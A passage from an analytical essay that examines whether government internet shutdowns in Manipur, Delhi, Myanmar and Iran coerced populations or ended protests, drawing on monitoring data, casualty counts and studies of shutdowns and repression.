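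In Manipur, too, residents could not get the internet restored by complying, since a Meitei neighbourhood that kept the peace stayed offline as long as there was fighting elsewhere. The government was trying to separate two hostile communities, and its control was uneven. Crowds looted thousands of weapons from police armouries despite the deployment of tens of thousands of soldiers and paramilitary police. People then withdrew into their own community's strongholds, where they could organise armed groups in person.

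The shutdown did not end the violence. By November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Manipur* (2026), the conflict between Meiteis and Kukis had killed at least 306 people, and another 49 were missing. Clashes between Kukis and Nagas, another hill people, had killed at least 50 more since February of that year. Rumours might have caused more killing in the first weeks if everyone had been online. However, the conflict has continued through long periods both with and without internet access, so online rumour is clearly not the only thing sustaining it.

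The shutdown also hid events that might have forced the state to act. On 4 May 2023, a mob stripped two Kuki women and paraded them through a field. A video of the assault reached the public only in July, about eleven weeks later. The shutdown probably accounts for much of that delay. Police announced their first arrest within a day or so of the video's appearance.

Manipur's government has kept shutting down the internet. India Today NE's *Manipur extends mobile internet suspension in five districts amid unrest concerns* (2026) cites a Software Freedom Law Centre count of 47 shutdowns in 2023 and 2024, totalling more than 5,000 hours, or about seven months. One began on 16 November 2024, after searchers recovered the bodies of three women and three children from two rivers. Mobile data was still suspended in nine districts in early December.

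Another shutdown began on 7 April 2026, after a bomb in a house killed a five-year-old boy and his baby sister. A crowd stormed a paramilitary camp, and security forces allegedly opened fire. Two people died and 29 were injured. The government imposed a curfew in parts of the state and cut off the internet in five districts that afternoon. Three more civilians had died by the time it extended the shutdown five days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Mobile internet suspension extended in parts of ethnic violence-hit Manipur*.

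In both cases the government restored fixed broadband first, after three days in 2024 and one day in 2026, and left mobile data off. The reason it gave in 2024, according to India Today NE's *Manipur*, was the hardship the cut was causing hospitals, schools and offices. The five districts cut off in 2026 contain most of the state's hospitals, government services and businesses, so a government that cuts off its own capital has to make exceptions almost at once.

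The shutdowns exempt connections that the state can supervise. According to India Today NE's *Manipur extends mobile internet suspension in five districts by two days* (2026), the home department said that it had no adequate means of regulating mobile traffic, so it kept all mobile internet off in those districts. An office with a fibre line therefore stayed online while a farmer who had only a phone was cut off, regardless of what either had done.

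### Do shutdowns make protests smaller?

Individual cases can't show what effect a shutdown had, because nobody knows what would have happened with the internet on. Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), the best-known attempt to answer this with Indian data, combined daily records of protest across India's states in 2016 with records of shutdowns, and compared how protests developed with and without a connection. (A bandh is a general strike that closes shops and stops transport.) Violent protest tended to increase during shutdowns. The results for peaceful protest were weak and inconsistent.

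His explanation is that peaceful protest needs much more coordination than a riot. Organisers have to agree on a route, tell people when to come and restrain anyone who might turn violent, which is all harder without phones. When a shutdown makes peaceful protest more difficult, some people riot instead.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of shutdowns is selection, since officials order them where they expect trouble. Suppose officials cut off ten districts, eight of which would otherwise have had riots, and the shutdown prevents two of those riots, leaving six. If only one of ten calm districts with working internet has a riot, violence looks six times as common under a shutdown, even though the shutdown reduced it by a quarter. *Disconnecting Dissent*, a later study of shutdowns and protest, makes this criticism of Rydzak's paper and several others, arguing that they do little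 about the problem beyond controlling for earlier unrest. Those controls help only partly, because officials may cut off a quiet town after an informer warns them of unrest planned for the next day.

For a fairer comparison, the same study uses places that should have lost the internet but accidentally kept a signal from masts in a neighbouring district. This is fairer because the strength of a stray signal has little to do with how angry people are. But places near a district border may differ from those in the middle, and people with a signal can pass news to people without one, so the method probably makes the difference between places with and without a signal less clear.

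Because the bias runs in the same direction as the finding, Rydzak's result is weak evidence that shutdowns cause violence, and his data can't rule out that shutdowns sometimes reduce protest. But the result does cast doubt on officials' confident claims that a shutdown worked whenever a town goes quiet.

### When the protesters won

Two protests in and around Delhi won concessions from the government that had ordered the shutdown. In January 2021, farmers were camped at the edges of the capital to demand the repeal of three agricultural laws. Singh (2026) recounts in *Explained* that the central government cut off the internet for 12 hours at five of these border areas on 26 January. Further suspensions followed. The farmers stayed, and the government repealed the laws that November, as Madapathi (2024) also relates in *Digital Barricades and Blackouts*.

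The second came in July 2026, when a protest movement called the Cockroach Janta Party gathered at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual protest ground. It wanted the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, to resign over the leak of the national medical entrance exam. The authorities issued seven orders suspending internet service in five days. According to Hindustan Times' *12-hour internet shutdown ordered at Jantar Mantar amid protest*, the cuts ended only after Pradhan resigned on 25 July and the protesters went home.

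Some protesters used Bitchat Mesh, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth, without the internet. The home ministry's cybercrime centre told GitHub, a code-sharing site, to take down the pages hosting the app. Geo News' *India ‘blocks' mobile internet in central Delhi amid ‘Cockroach' protests* (2026) reported that digital payments were failing for street vendors and restaurants.

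If the July cuts were meant to make the protesters give up, they failed. They may have limited the size of the crowd, but not enough to save the minister.

The authorities did much more than cut the internet when the movement called people back on 10 October, this time to demand the resignation of the chief election commissioner. The Pioneer's *Mobile Internet Suspended in Central Delhi for 24 Hours* (2026) lists the closure of entrances and exits at 57 metro stations and the cancellation of long-distance trains due in Delhi that morning. Police took thousands of protesters to stadiums and community centres that the city had designated as temporary jails. Lama, in *Not just Jantar Mantar, internet suspended at 8 other locations*, reports that the home ministry approved suspending mobile data within 500 metres of at least eight such sites.

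With the stations closed and so many marchers in custody, there was much less left for the data cut to prevent. The cuts around the jails may have served mainly to stop detainees from posting and supporters from gathering outside. Those cuts would have had no purpose if police had not already jailed people there.

### Rakhine and Chin, 2019 to 2021

Myanmar's first long regional shutdown began under the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. On 20 June 2019, the communications ministry ordered phone companies to stop mobile internet traffic in eight townships of Rakhine State and one in neighbouring Chin State. The army was fighting there against the Arakan Army, a rebel force that wants self-rule for the Rakhine people. According to ARTICLE 19's *Briefing Paper* (2019), the ministry cited "disturbances of peace" and the use of the internet to coordinate illegal activities. Two days after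 the order, an army spokesman said the army had no information about the shutdown, according to The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar orders internet shutdown*.

The ministry relied on Section 77 of the Telecommunications Law, which lets it tell a phone company to suspend a service, intercept communications or hand over information whenever an "emergency situation" arises (Amnesty International, 2021). The order had no end date, as the Norwegian operator Telenor disclosed in *Network shutdown in Myanmar, 21 June 2019* (2019). Telenor later said it had told the authorities of its grave concern about an "ambiguous and indefinite" shutdown, but it complied with the order. Voice calls and text messages kept working.

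More than a million people in Myanmar lost mobile data. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* (2020) records that five townships regained it in September 2019 and lost it again in February 2020. When the pandemic began, aid workers told Human Rights Watch that people in some villages didn't know there was an outbreak. Local groups also had trouble coordinating aid and checking that their staff were safe.

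The shutdown had no clear benefit. Villagers could not end it by taking any particular action, and the Arakan Army kept fighting until an informal truce in November 2020, by which point it controlled more of the countryside. Manila Bulletin's *World's longest internet shutdown ends in parts of Myanmar* (2021) reports that full service returned to most of the affected townships only on 3 February 2021, after 19 months. The army had seized power two days earlier. The generals now faced opposition across the country and probably wanted to keep the Arakan Army from joining it, in which case restoring service was more useful to them than cutting it had been.

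### The coup and the phone companies

Elsewhere in Myanmar, the generals blocked Facebook and other social media, with little effect, then cut mobile data at night, and in March 2021 cut it altogether. TRT World's *Internet access restricted in Myanmar as information blackout worsens* reports that in April fibre connections were also failing and police in some towns were confiscating satellite dishes. By then, security forces had killed at least 598 protesters and bystanders. People still protested the day after troops killed 11 people.

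Over the following months, mass arrests and shootings reduced the crowds, and thousands of opponents joined or formed armed groups. The data cuts may have made demonstrations harder to organise, but the army was also shooting people, which seems enough to explain why fewer marched.

The generals also wanted to intercept communications. Telenor published the government's shutdown orders until mid-February 2021, when it said it no longer could. It then decided to leave Myanmar, saying that the authorities were pressing all operators to activate interception equipment and that complying would violate European sanctions and its own values. In 2022 it sold its business there to a Lebanese company, which partnered with a Burmese firm that had links to the army. Ooredoo, a Qatari operator, agreed to sell its network the same year. The state owned one of the other two operators, and the army owned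 part of the other.

After the foreign companies left, the army could cut off a township with less risk of an operator objecting or telling anyone. But the remaining operators could shut down service only where their masts still worked. Fighting had damaged many masts, and engineers could not safely reach others, so it is often unclear whether a lost signal in a war zone was caused by a shutdown or a broken mast.

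### The "four cuts"

Phone cuts fitted easily into the "four cuts", a doctrine Myanmar's army developed in the 1960s while fighting communist and Karen rebels. Guerrillas get food, money, information and recruits from villagers, so the army tries to cut off all four by separating the two groups. In practice, soldiers have moved whole villages to guarded sites, burned crops and houses, and treated anyone who stayed behind as an enemy.

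This takes many soldiers. Cutting off phone service can be done from an office and has some of the same effects, since it disrupts the flow of information and, where people rely on mobile banking, money. DVB (2026), a Burmese news organisation critical of the army, attributes the loss of phone and internet service in Rakhine since 2023 to the doctrine.

The free-expression group Athan counted about 80 townships in Myanmar where service had been cut in early 2024. According to India Today NE's *Myanmar Junta cuts internet and phone lines in 80 townships*, these included all 17 in Rakhine, five of the seven in Kayah, and 27 of the 34 in Sagaing, a northwestern region that became a centre of armed resistance after the coup. Some places lost all service, while others kept voice calls or a weak signal. Banking and money transfers stopped in Rakhine, and reliable news stopped coming out.

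The junta imposed 76 of the 95 shutdowns in 2025. Of the rest, Access Now's *One region, half the world’s shutdowns* (2026) attributes three to the Arakan Army, three to the Ta'ang National Liberation Army, smaller numbers to other resistance bodies, two to Thai authorities and one to Chinese authorities. Some resistance forces closed satellite internet cafés because they feared informers were leaking information.

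Cutting off phone service can also warn people of an attack. In January 2025, the army cut off internet and phone service in Tamu, a township on the Indian border, while its aircraft were bombing nearby towns. This stopped people from using their phones to warn one another. But an aid worker quoted by Rosson and Anthonio said that people there had learned that an air strike usually followed a shutdown, so they watched their phones and ran to underground shelters as soon as the signal dropped.

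Two months later an earthquake killed more than 2,000 people and affected at least 67 townships, and the shutdowns badly hampered the rescue. Such harm falls on whoever is under the rubble. It puts no pressure on an armed group to surrender and may even help it recruit.

### Satellite terminals

The main way around the cuts is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. A terminal the size of a large book or a pizza box can connect a village without a local mast or cable. Starlink isn't officially available in Myanmar, so people buy terminals abroad and smuggle them in. The government in exile uses them to run schools and hospitals remotely. The Arakan Army licensed terminals to the public after it took most of the townships in Rakhine.

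The junta can confiscate satellite terminals and arrest their owners only where its soldiers can reach them, so it has few ways to cut off satellite service in rebel territory. Rosson and Anthonio count eight shutdowns of satellite service across Myanmar in 2025. Six groups imposed them by closing cafés, making arrests or seizing equipment, all of which require people on the ground.

SpaceX can cut off Starlink terminals from the United States. In October 2025, it said it had cut off more than 2,500 devices at scam centres, the guarded compounds in Myanmar's borderlands from which criminals defraud people around the world. In July 2026, Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup and had become president that April, complained to parliament about the scammers' use of Starlink (The Straits Times, *Myanmar leader says Starlink used by scam centres*). SpaceX also announced that month that customers could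 use a terminal outside its country of registration for only 30 days in a row. After that, they have to move the account to the country they are in, which people in Myanmar can't do.

SpaceX's crackdown on scammers soon cut off other users too. The New York Sun's *SpaceX’s Crackdown on Scammers Is Quietly Killing Burma’s Hospitals Too* reports that doctors at a hospital in Karenni State, also known as Kayah, lost their signal and received a message saying only that the account had broken the rules. In Rakhine, a local provider told DVB that more than 120 terminals had stopped working since 18 November 2026.

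Miners at Maw Chi, a tungsten mine that rebels captured about two years ago, used to get Starlink warnings from observers near an air base when a military aircraft took off. On 1 September 2026, no warning came, and an air strike killed five people and injured six. A local rebel commander said that one of the terminals in the warning system had lost its connection, according to Internazionale's *La ribellione indebolita dai capricci di Starlink* (2026). SpaceX has not said publicly which terminals it is cutting off or why, but it has told some aid workers that it is acting against scam centres under pressure from Washington.

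Satellite internet lets rebel areas stay online during government shutdowns, but it also makes them depend on a company that can cut off individual accounts without having anyone in the country. Nothing suggests that SpaceX is trying to extract a concession from the rebels. A company or government that wanted to would have considerable leverage, since smuggled terminals can cost up to $8,500 each and there is no comparable alternative.

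Richer targets are harder to coerce by cutting off services. In 2025, Thailand twice cut off electricity, phones and internet to areas across its border to put pressure on scam centres there. The centres switched to generators and Starlink, and some started selling power to local residents at a large markup. The cuts mostly hurt people who had no control over the scammers.

### Holding the ground and losing it

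On 27 October 2023, the Arakan Army and two allied groups launched an offensive in Shan State, in northeastern Myanmar. Over the next ten months they took dozens of towns there, including Lashio, the seat of a Myanmar army regional command. The Arakan Army opened a second front in Rakhine in November 2023 and captured 14 of the state's 17 townships by the end of 2024, while the state had little or no phone service.

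Myanmar has the same selection problem as India. The army cut off places where it was already weak, so losing them doesn't prove the shutdowns were useless, and it might have lost them sooner without the shutdowns. But the Arakan Army's advance does show that a determined force can organise, fight and then govern through a blackout of more than a year, helped by radios and smuggled terminals.

In Kashmir, the state could follow a shutdown with checkpoints, arrests and phone searches, and restore service once it judged the danger had passed. In rebel-held Rakhine, the army had no forces there to exploit the confusion. It could still bomb people who had less warning and make their lives poorer, but this did not win back the townships. In both countries, the shutdowns seem to have helped the security forces do what they could already do, and to have hidden how they did it.

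The army has since recovered some ground in Shan State. It retook Nawnghkio in July 2025 and Kyaukme and Hsipaw that October, with conscripts, drones and heavy air strikes. It got Lashio back in April 2025 without fighting. China wanted the rebel group that held the city, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army, to hand it over. The group's home territory on the Chinese border depends on China for much of its electricity, internet and trade. During 2024, Chinese authorities reportedly cut off all of these.

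China's cut-off was much closer to Truman's treatment of the French than the Indian or Burmese internet shutdowns were. China made a specific demand of a group that could meet it, and it could restore the supplies afterwards. The rebels gave up the largest city they had taken without China sending troops to force them out. The cut-off can't be the whole reason, because China also had other leverage and was reportedly holding the group's leader in Yunnan.

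## What did Iran's internet blackouts achieve, and what else did the state need?

Iran's government has had police and soldiers in the cities it disconnected, whereas Myanmar's army often cut off places it could no longer police. Most of Iran's foreign internet traffic passes through one state company. Since 2019 the government has cut or restricted the internet during three waves of protest and two wars. The longest cut began at the end of February 2026 and lasted about 88 days.

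### One gateway and a domestic network

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that two gateways connect Iran to the rest of the internet. The state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries most of the traffic, and a research institute called IPM mainly serves universities. Phone and internet companies rely on TIC for their foreign connections, so one order to TIC can cut off all their customers without the companies acting.

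Measurements from January 2026 fit this account. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, counted the Iranian machines that a scanning service could detect from abroad. Between 7 and 16 January the count fell by 98.7 per cent for state telecoms, 95.5 per cent for commercial providers and 94.4 per cent for mobile networks. Companies acting independently would probably not have recorded such similar falls.

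TIC has changed how it disconnects the country. In 2019 it withdrew some of its routes, and the share of Iranian address blocks that foreign networks could reach fell from about 85 to 55 per cent. In later shutdowns it left nearly all the routes in place and discarded traffic at the gateway. Filterwatch (2026), a project that tracks Iranian censorship for a human rights group, infers that TIC kept the routes to let approved traffic through. The newer method is also harder to detect, because the country still appears to be online to anyone monitoring only the routes.

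The National Information Network consists of networks and data centres inside Iran that host banks, government services, messaging apps and shops. Data travelling from a phone in Shiraz to a server in Tehran never crosses the border, so a ride-hailing app can keep working while Instagram is down. For years the authorities have pushed people towards domestic services by making the foreign internet more expensive and harder to use. As more people switch, cutting off the foreign internet does the state less harm.

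### Who stays online

The authorities can whitelist a foreign service for everyone, or give particular people access to the whole internet (Filterwatch, *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown*, 2026). In early 2026 the whitelisted services included Google Search, Gmail, Google Maps, ChatGPT, GitHub and the main app stores. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X remained blocked, although many Iranians reached them through VPNs when the VPNs worked.

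Officials and other trusted people have "white SIM cards" that give them unfiltered internet access. While most of the country was offline in January, news agencies close to the security forces kept posting on Telegram and X, and Mohammad Marandi, a professor and government adviser, gave interviews to foreign broadcasters over high-quality video. Merchants could apply for a connection at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to misuse the connection. Capacity, a telecoms trade publication, reported that some merchants got only 20 minutes of supervised access a day. A wartime scheme later gave access to groups such as registered freelancers and academics, according to IPinfo, which collects data on internet addresses.

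Granting internet access individually gives people a reason to comply that a nationwide cut does not, because a merchant who breaks his pledge can lose his connection while his competitors stay online. The state could also restore access in exchange for public statements. A possible example is a Telegram channel linked to Hassan Khomeini, grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, which came back on 13 January 2026, the same day he publicly condemned the protests. The timing may be a coincidence, and nobody has published evidence of a bargain.

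Approving individuals takes staff, who have to check identities, decide which professions qualify and watch for people who share or sell their access.

### November 2019

On 15 November 2019 the government raised petrol prices by as much as 200 per cent overnight, and protests spread to dozens of cities. It cut the internet the next day. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by Georgia Tech's outage-monitoring project IODA, dates the near-complete cut from the evening of 16 November to the morning of the 21st. NetBlocks, another monitoring group, put connectivity at about 5 per cent of normal. Most people could still use Iran's domestic network.

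The government said it was protecting public order. Its spokesman, Ali Rabiei, said internet service would return gradually to provinces where there was some assurance that people would not abuse it. This was the closest any of the Iranian blackouts came to an open coercive offer, since a province could expect to get service back by staying quiet.

Iranians had little chance to consider the offer on its own, because security forces were already shooting. Police, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and the Basij, a volunteer militia under the IRGC, fired on crowds in many cities and arrested thousands of people. The interior minister later suggested that around 225 people had died. Amnesty International documented more than 300 deaths, and Reuters, citing unnamed interior ministry officials, reported about 1,500. The protests ended within about a week, and the price rise stayed in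 place.

### The mobile curfews of 2022

Protests spread across Iran after Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman whom the morality police had arrested over her headscarf, died in custody on 16 September 2022. This time the authorities mainly cut mobile data at night, when people gathered, and left fixed lines running. They also blocked apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Officials again cited security. IODA recorded about 100 hours of mobile shutdown over two weeks. Total traffic fell much less than in 2019, and fixed-line use rose during the nightly cuts, so the state avoided much of the economic damage.

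The nightly internet curfews may have reduced the size of some evening protests, but the main protest movement continued into early 2023, months after the curfews had stopped. Security forces used live ammunition and shotguns, and police arrested around 20,000 people. Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, counted 551 protesters killed, while officials put the death toll at a little over 200, including members of the security forces. The state also executed several protesters. It kept its headscarf law, although many women in the large cities now openly ignore it.

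### The war of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the two countries fought for twelve days. The Iranian government restricted the internet soon after the war began and then cut it almost completely. IODA describes a shutdown over four days, and Filterwatch puts the severe phase at 60.5 hours. Aceto and colleagues count about two weeks, including the slower service before and after. Filterwatch (2025) reports that international traffic fell by about 90 per cent. Domestic services stayed up, and millions of people kept some access to the global internet through VPNs and similar tools.

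The government said it cut off the internet to stop Israeli cyberattacks. The danger was real, since hackers had already shut down Iran's petrol stations twice and, during the war, had attacked a large bank and a cryptocurrency exchange. But disconnecting tens of millions of people may not have been a sensible defence. By the government's count, Israeli strikes killed more than 1,000 people. Police later said they had arrested 21,000 suspects during the war.

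No mass protest was under way during the June blackout, so it is of little use for judging coercion. But it let TIC practise cutting foreign traffic at the gateway while keeping domestic services running.

### The protests of January 2026

Protests over the falling currency and the cost of living began on 28 December 2025 and soon turned against the government. At first the authorities disrupted service around Tehran's Grand Bazaar, universities and other places where people gathered. Phones often showed a connection that carried almost no data. Nationwide traffic had recovered by 5 January, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*, so the disruption remained mostly local.

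It did not stop the protests from growing. They expanded sharply on 8 January, and the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates Iran's security policy, ordered TIC to cut off the country. Foreign traffic fell almost to zero that evening, and IODA found that only about 3 per cent of the networks it normally probes still responded. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) estimated that the blackout affected 92 million people. Officials presented the crackdown as a response to terrorism directed from abroad.

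The cut also took down much of the domestic network, including the white SIM cards, text messages and many landlines. Banking and government services failed too, according to Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026). Filterwatch thinks the authorities chose to stop all communication, whatever the consequences. IODA cites a different explanation from Project Ainita, another group that follows Iran's internet, which thought the shutdown looked rushed. If Ainita is right, the authorities disconnected some of their own people by mistake.

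Security forces were shooting protesters before the national blackout. On 3 January the IRGC and Basij killed at least five people in Malekshahi, a small town in the west. Much of the killing appears to have happened over 8 and 9 January, once the country was offline. The government later put the death toll at 3,117. The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), which verifies individual cases, had counted 6,488 deaths by late January, including 209 people on the government side. Health officials quoted by *Time* put the toll at around 30,000, and Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based in London, put it at about 36,500. HRANA also recorded more than 42,000 arrests.

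Large street protests had mostly ended by mid-January. Text messaging returned on 15 and 16 January, domestic platforms on the 17th and Google Search on the 18th. Broader access followed between the 23rd and the 27th. Sources differ on how long the cut lasted because they treat different steps as its end. New Lines Magazine says about seven days, Aceto and colleagues say ten, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka say seventeen. According to Filterwatch, traffic in mid-February was still at 59 per cent of its earlier level.

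The state could make phone companies comply with its orders. During the shutdown, a man with a background in the defence industry replaced Alireza Rafiei as chief executive of Irancell, one of the largest mobile operators. Public reports suggested that Rafiei had resisted the blackout, but industry insiders told Filterwatch that he had only disagreed about how to carry it out.

### The 88-day blackout

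The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Iranian government cut off the internet again the same day. NetBlocks put connectivity at 4 per cent of normal at first and about 1 per cent by March. On 18 March, the day with the least activity, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found about 3,700 machines responding from Iran, compared with roughly 800,000 before the January shutdown. Much of what still worked belonged to mobile operators' core systems, hosting companies, the state's main network and TIC.

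The government cited espionage, surveillance and cyberattacks to justify the blackout, but kept it going for almost seven weeks after a ceasefire on 8 April, when those reasons had presumably become less pressing. President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered the internet back on 25 May, and service began returning the next day. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reported that an administrative court then suspended the committee decision approving the return. Connectivity still rose from 34 to 86 per cent of normal within hours, according to Ynetnews' *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout*.

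Estimates of deaths in Iran during the war range from about 3,400 (United Nations) to 7,650 (the Kurdish human rights group Hengaw). Foreign strikes caused many of these deaths, so the total does not measure what Iranian security forces did under the blackout. The government survived the war, although Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's rule ended on the first day of fighting. Bombing, fear of arrest and the killings in January would all have kept people off the streets, so it is impossible to say how much the blackout added.

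Service did not return to normal afterwards. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported in late June that speeds had fallen further and that people had great difficulty reaching Instagram and TikTok, even with VPNs.

### Satellite terminals and jamming

TIC cannot cut off a Starlink terminal, because its signal goes straight to a satellite. Iran bans the terminals, but activists and others had smuggled in about 50,000 since 2022, according to Aceto and colleagues. SpaceX waived its subscription fees for Iranians in mid-January. Volunteers also shared their connections, which Filterwatch says put thousands of people online.

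Fifty thousand terminals is about one for every 1,800 Iranians. Even if each served twenty people, only around 1 per cent of the population would have had access, so Starlink could not replace the phone network for organising protests across the country. But one working terminal is enough to send a video abroad, and people can carry recordings to it on a memory card. Satellite internet therefore makes it much harder to hide killings.

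The authorities fought it with radio interference. A terminal uses GPS to locate itself and find the satellites, so jamming GPS can disrupt the connection. From about 11 January, users in some areas lost up to 80 per cent of their data, while others had much less trouble. The uneven results are unsurprising, because a jammer on the ground covers a limited area and Iran is about three times the size of France.

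Officials claimed to have cut off 40,000 Starlink terminals. Security forces also went from house to house confiscating satellite dishes, and people risked arrest for using Starlink.

Some people tried to communicate without any outside connection. Noghteha, an Iranian version of the Bluetooth messaging app Bitchat, had more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January. Such apps are useful within a crowd but slow over long distances. Nobody had independently checked Noghteha's security, so protesters could not know whether using it would expose them.

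### What the blackouts cost

The January shutdown cost the economy about 5 trillion tomans a day. The communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, acknowledged losses of $35.7 million a day, which is the same amount at 140,000 tomans to the dollar. Ynetnews puts the loss from the wartime cut at $30 million to $40 million a day, which would come to $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion over 88 days. An Iranian business leader thought the true figure was about twice as high once indirect losses were included. Dovhaniuk's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* gives just over $6 million a day, which may cover a narrower set of businesses.

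These estimates are rough, particularly during a war in which bombs and sanctions were also damaging the economy. They leave out many losses that are hard to price, such as a student's missed application or the time a family spends trying to find out whether a relative is alive. About 5 million jobs depend on internet access, according to Ynetnews. The government claimed that businesses had moved from Instagram to domestic apps, but online sellers said they had far fewer customers there.

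The blackouts also hurt the state, because it had spent years persuading Iranians to use domestic networks for banking and public services. It began restoring the domestic network after nine days in January but kept most foreign traffic blocked for almost three months in the spring, most likely because cutting domestic services hurt the state too much. A country without its own network would probably have to end a total blackout sooner.

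### Did the cuts make organising harder?

The blackouts must have made some organising harder. Protesters in January could not arrange a meeting by text message or warn a friend in another district about a roadblock. But protests do not necessarily shrink when organising gets harder, as a well-known argument about Egypt shows.

Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones early on 28 January 2011, three days into the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak. Mobile calls came back the next day and the internet on 2 February. In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), Navid Hassanpour used press and other accounts to map each day's protests in Cairo and compared the pattern before and after the cut. On 28 January the protests spread from Tahrir Square and a few other places to many parts of the city. Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

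Hassanpour supports his reading with a model in which people join a protest once enough of the people they hear from are joining. A woman might be willing to protest if half of the people she hears from do. If she follows twenty people online and only four are protesting, she stays at home. If the internet goes down and she hears only from six neighbours, three of whom are protesting, she goes out. The shutdown can start many small protests among people who would otherwise have seen that most of the country was staying indoors. It also gives people who had ignored the unrest a reason to go out and ask what is happening. Police may find many scattered crowds harder to control than one large one.

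The Egyptian evidence is weaker than the model. Activists had already called a "Friday of Anger" for 28 January, and people set out from mosques all over Cairo after midday prayers, which alone would have spread the protests. Police also withdrew from much of the city that evening, and the army moved in but did not open fire on the crowds. We can't separate the effects of these events from those of the shutdown using one day in one city. Rydzak's finding that violent protest increased during Indian shutdowns gives the model some support, but it is also uncertain because officials chose where to cut service.

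The comparison with Egypt shows that a nearly complete blackout is not enough to end an uprising. Mubarak lost the police and could not count on the army. In Iran the security forces kept shooting, and the government stayed in power.

### Did they hide the killings?

The blackouts delayed the news. In 2019 Reuters took more than a month to publish its figure of 1,500 deaths. The highest estimate of the death toll for January 2026 is almost twelve times the official one, and the blackout is probably one reason nobody has been able to narrow the gap. Families could not easily report a missing person to groups abroad, and doctors had trouble sending out hospital records.

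But the delay did not stop the United Nations Human Rights Council from condemning the killing of thousands of people and extending its investigation for two years on 23 January, while most Iranians were still offline. The council voted even though foreign governments could hardly have known the exact death toll by then.

In *Pulling the Plug* (2015), Anita Gohdes tested whether governments use internet blackouts to conceal killings. She compared daily records of killings by Syrian government forces with several nationwide internet outages during the first years of the civil war. The government killed significantly more people during outages, especially where its forces were fighting armed rebels. It may have cut the internet to hide massacres, or to hinder its opponents during an offensive.

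To tell these explanations apart, Gohdes estimated how many deaths went unrecorded. Several Syrian groups kept separate lists of victims, and the overlap between two lists can be used to estimate how many victims are missing from both. Suppose one list has 100 names and another has 80, with 40 people on both. The first list includes half the people on the second, so it probably includes about half of all victims, which makes the total around 200. Together the lists contain 140 different people, so about 60 are missing. If governments cut the internet to hide deaths, the missing share should rise during outages, but Gohdes found no sign that it did.

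Her results fit military use of the outages better than concealment, but there were only a few nationwide outages, and the government chose when they happened. The army would still have launched its offensives with the internet on, so there might have been just as many killings. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't much change a person's chance of being on another, unless the analyst can correct for it. Iranian activists could not collect names as Syrian activists did in rebel-held towns, because the Iranian state controlled the hospitals, morgues and cemeteries. Concealment may therefore work better in Iran than it did in Syria.

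Gohdes's later article, *Repression Technology* (2020), used software to sort tens of thousands of Syrian killings into those aimed at particular people and those that were indiscriminate. The government carried out more targeted killings in provinces with better internet access and killed more indiscriminately in those with little. She argues that online surveillance helps the security services find people, and that they lose this help when they cut the connection. These are associations, and the areas with poor access often also had the heaviest fighting. But the findings suggest another reason for Iran to keep its people on a domestic network, where the authorities can still watch them.

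Hiding killings also makes them less effective at frightening people. A protester in Mashhad who has not heard about the shootings in Tehran has less reason to stay at home. But the killings in 2026 were so widespread that many people will have heard gunfire or known a victim, which may be why the blackout did not noticeably weaken the killings' deterrent effect.

### Did they wear people down?

People lost income and could not reach relatives during the blackouts, and Sahebi (2026) argues in *The Internet Returned. Normalcy Did Not* that the psychological damage continued after service came back. Amjadi (2026), in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*, treats the long blackout as a way of governing during the war. That seems a better description than coercion, because the government made no demand that people could meet to end the blackout.

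In the earlier formula, q was high. People who stopped protesting in January got back a slower, more heavily filtered internet, then lost it again five weeks later. After the April ceasefire they stayed offline even though there was no large protest movement left to punish. Anyone deciding whether to join the next demonstration could reasonably expect the government to cut the internet again whatever they did.

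The blackout also put pressure on the government, because businesses and even parts of the government wanted the internet back. Pezeshkian had to overcome resistance within the state to restore it.

### Did a blackout ever end protest on its own?

None of the Iranian cases shows that a blackout alone can end protest, because the state always used other forms of force as well. The Internet Society goes further in *Internet Shutdowns*, saying there is no evidence that shutdowns achieve their goals at all. That seems too strong if the goal is to delay news of killings or make it harder for a crowd to assemble.

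| Blackout | Length | Force used around the same time | What happened to protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 5 days | Gunfire in many cities; thousands of arrests | Over within about a week |
| Autumn 2022 | About 100 hours, at night, on mobile networks | Gunfire; around 20,000 arrests; later executions | Continued for months after the curfews |
| June 2025 | 2.5 days to 2 weeks | Wartime arrests | No mass protest to end |
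| January 2026 | 7 to 17 days | Mass shootings; more than 42,000 arrests | Large protests mostly over by mid-month |
| February to May 2026 | About 88 days | War; security forces still in place | Large protests had ended in January |

The two protest waves that ended quickly, in 2019 and January 2026, were the ones in which the state combined a national blackout with mass killing within a few days. The blackout may have helped by keeping crowds apart while the security forces attacked them, but the shooting could explain the result on its own. It is much harder to argue that the blackout alone could, because Egypt's protests grew during a blackout and Iran's continued for months after the curfews of 2022.

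The International Institute for Strategic Studies estimates that the IRGC has about 190,000 personnel, not counting the Basij or the ordinary police. No reliable figure exists for how many of them the government sent into the streets in January. TIC needed only a few engineers to disconnect the country, but the government still relied on a very large armed force to clear the streets, make arrests and search homes for satellite dishes.

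## Did attacks on Ukraine's power grid coerce the country?

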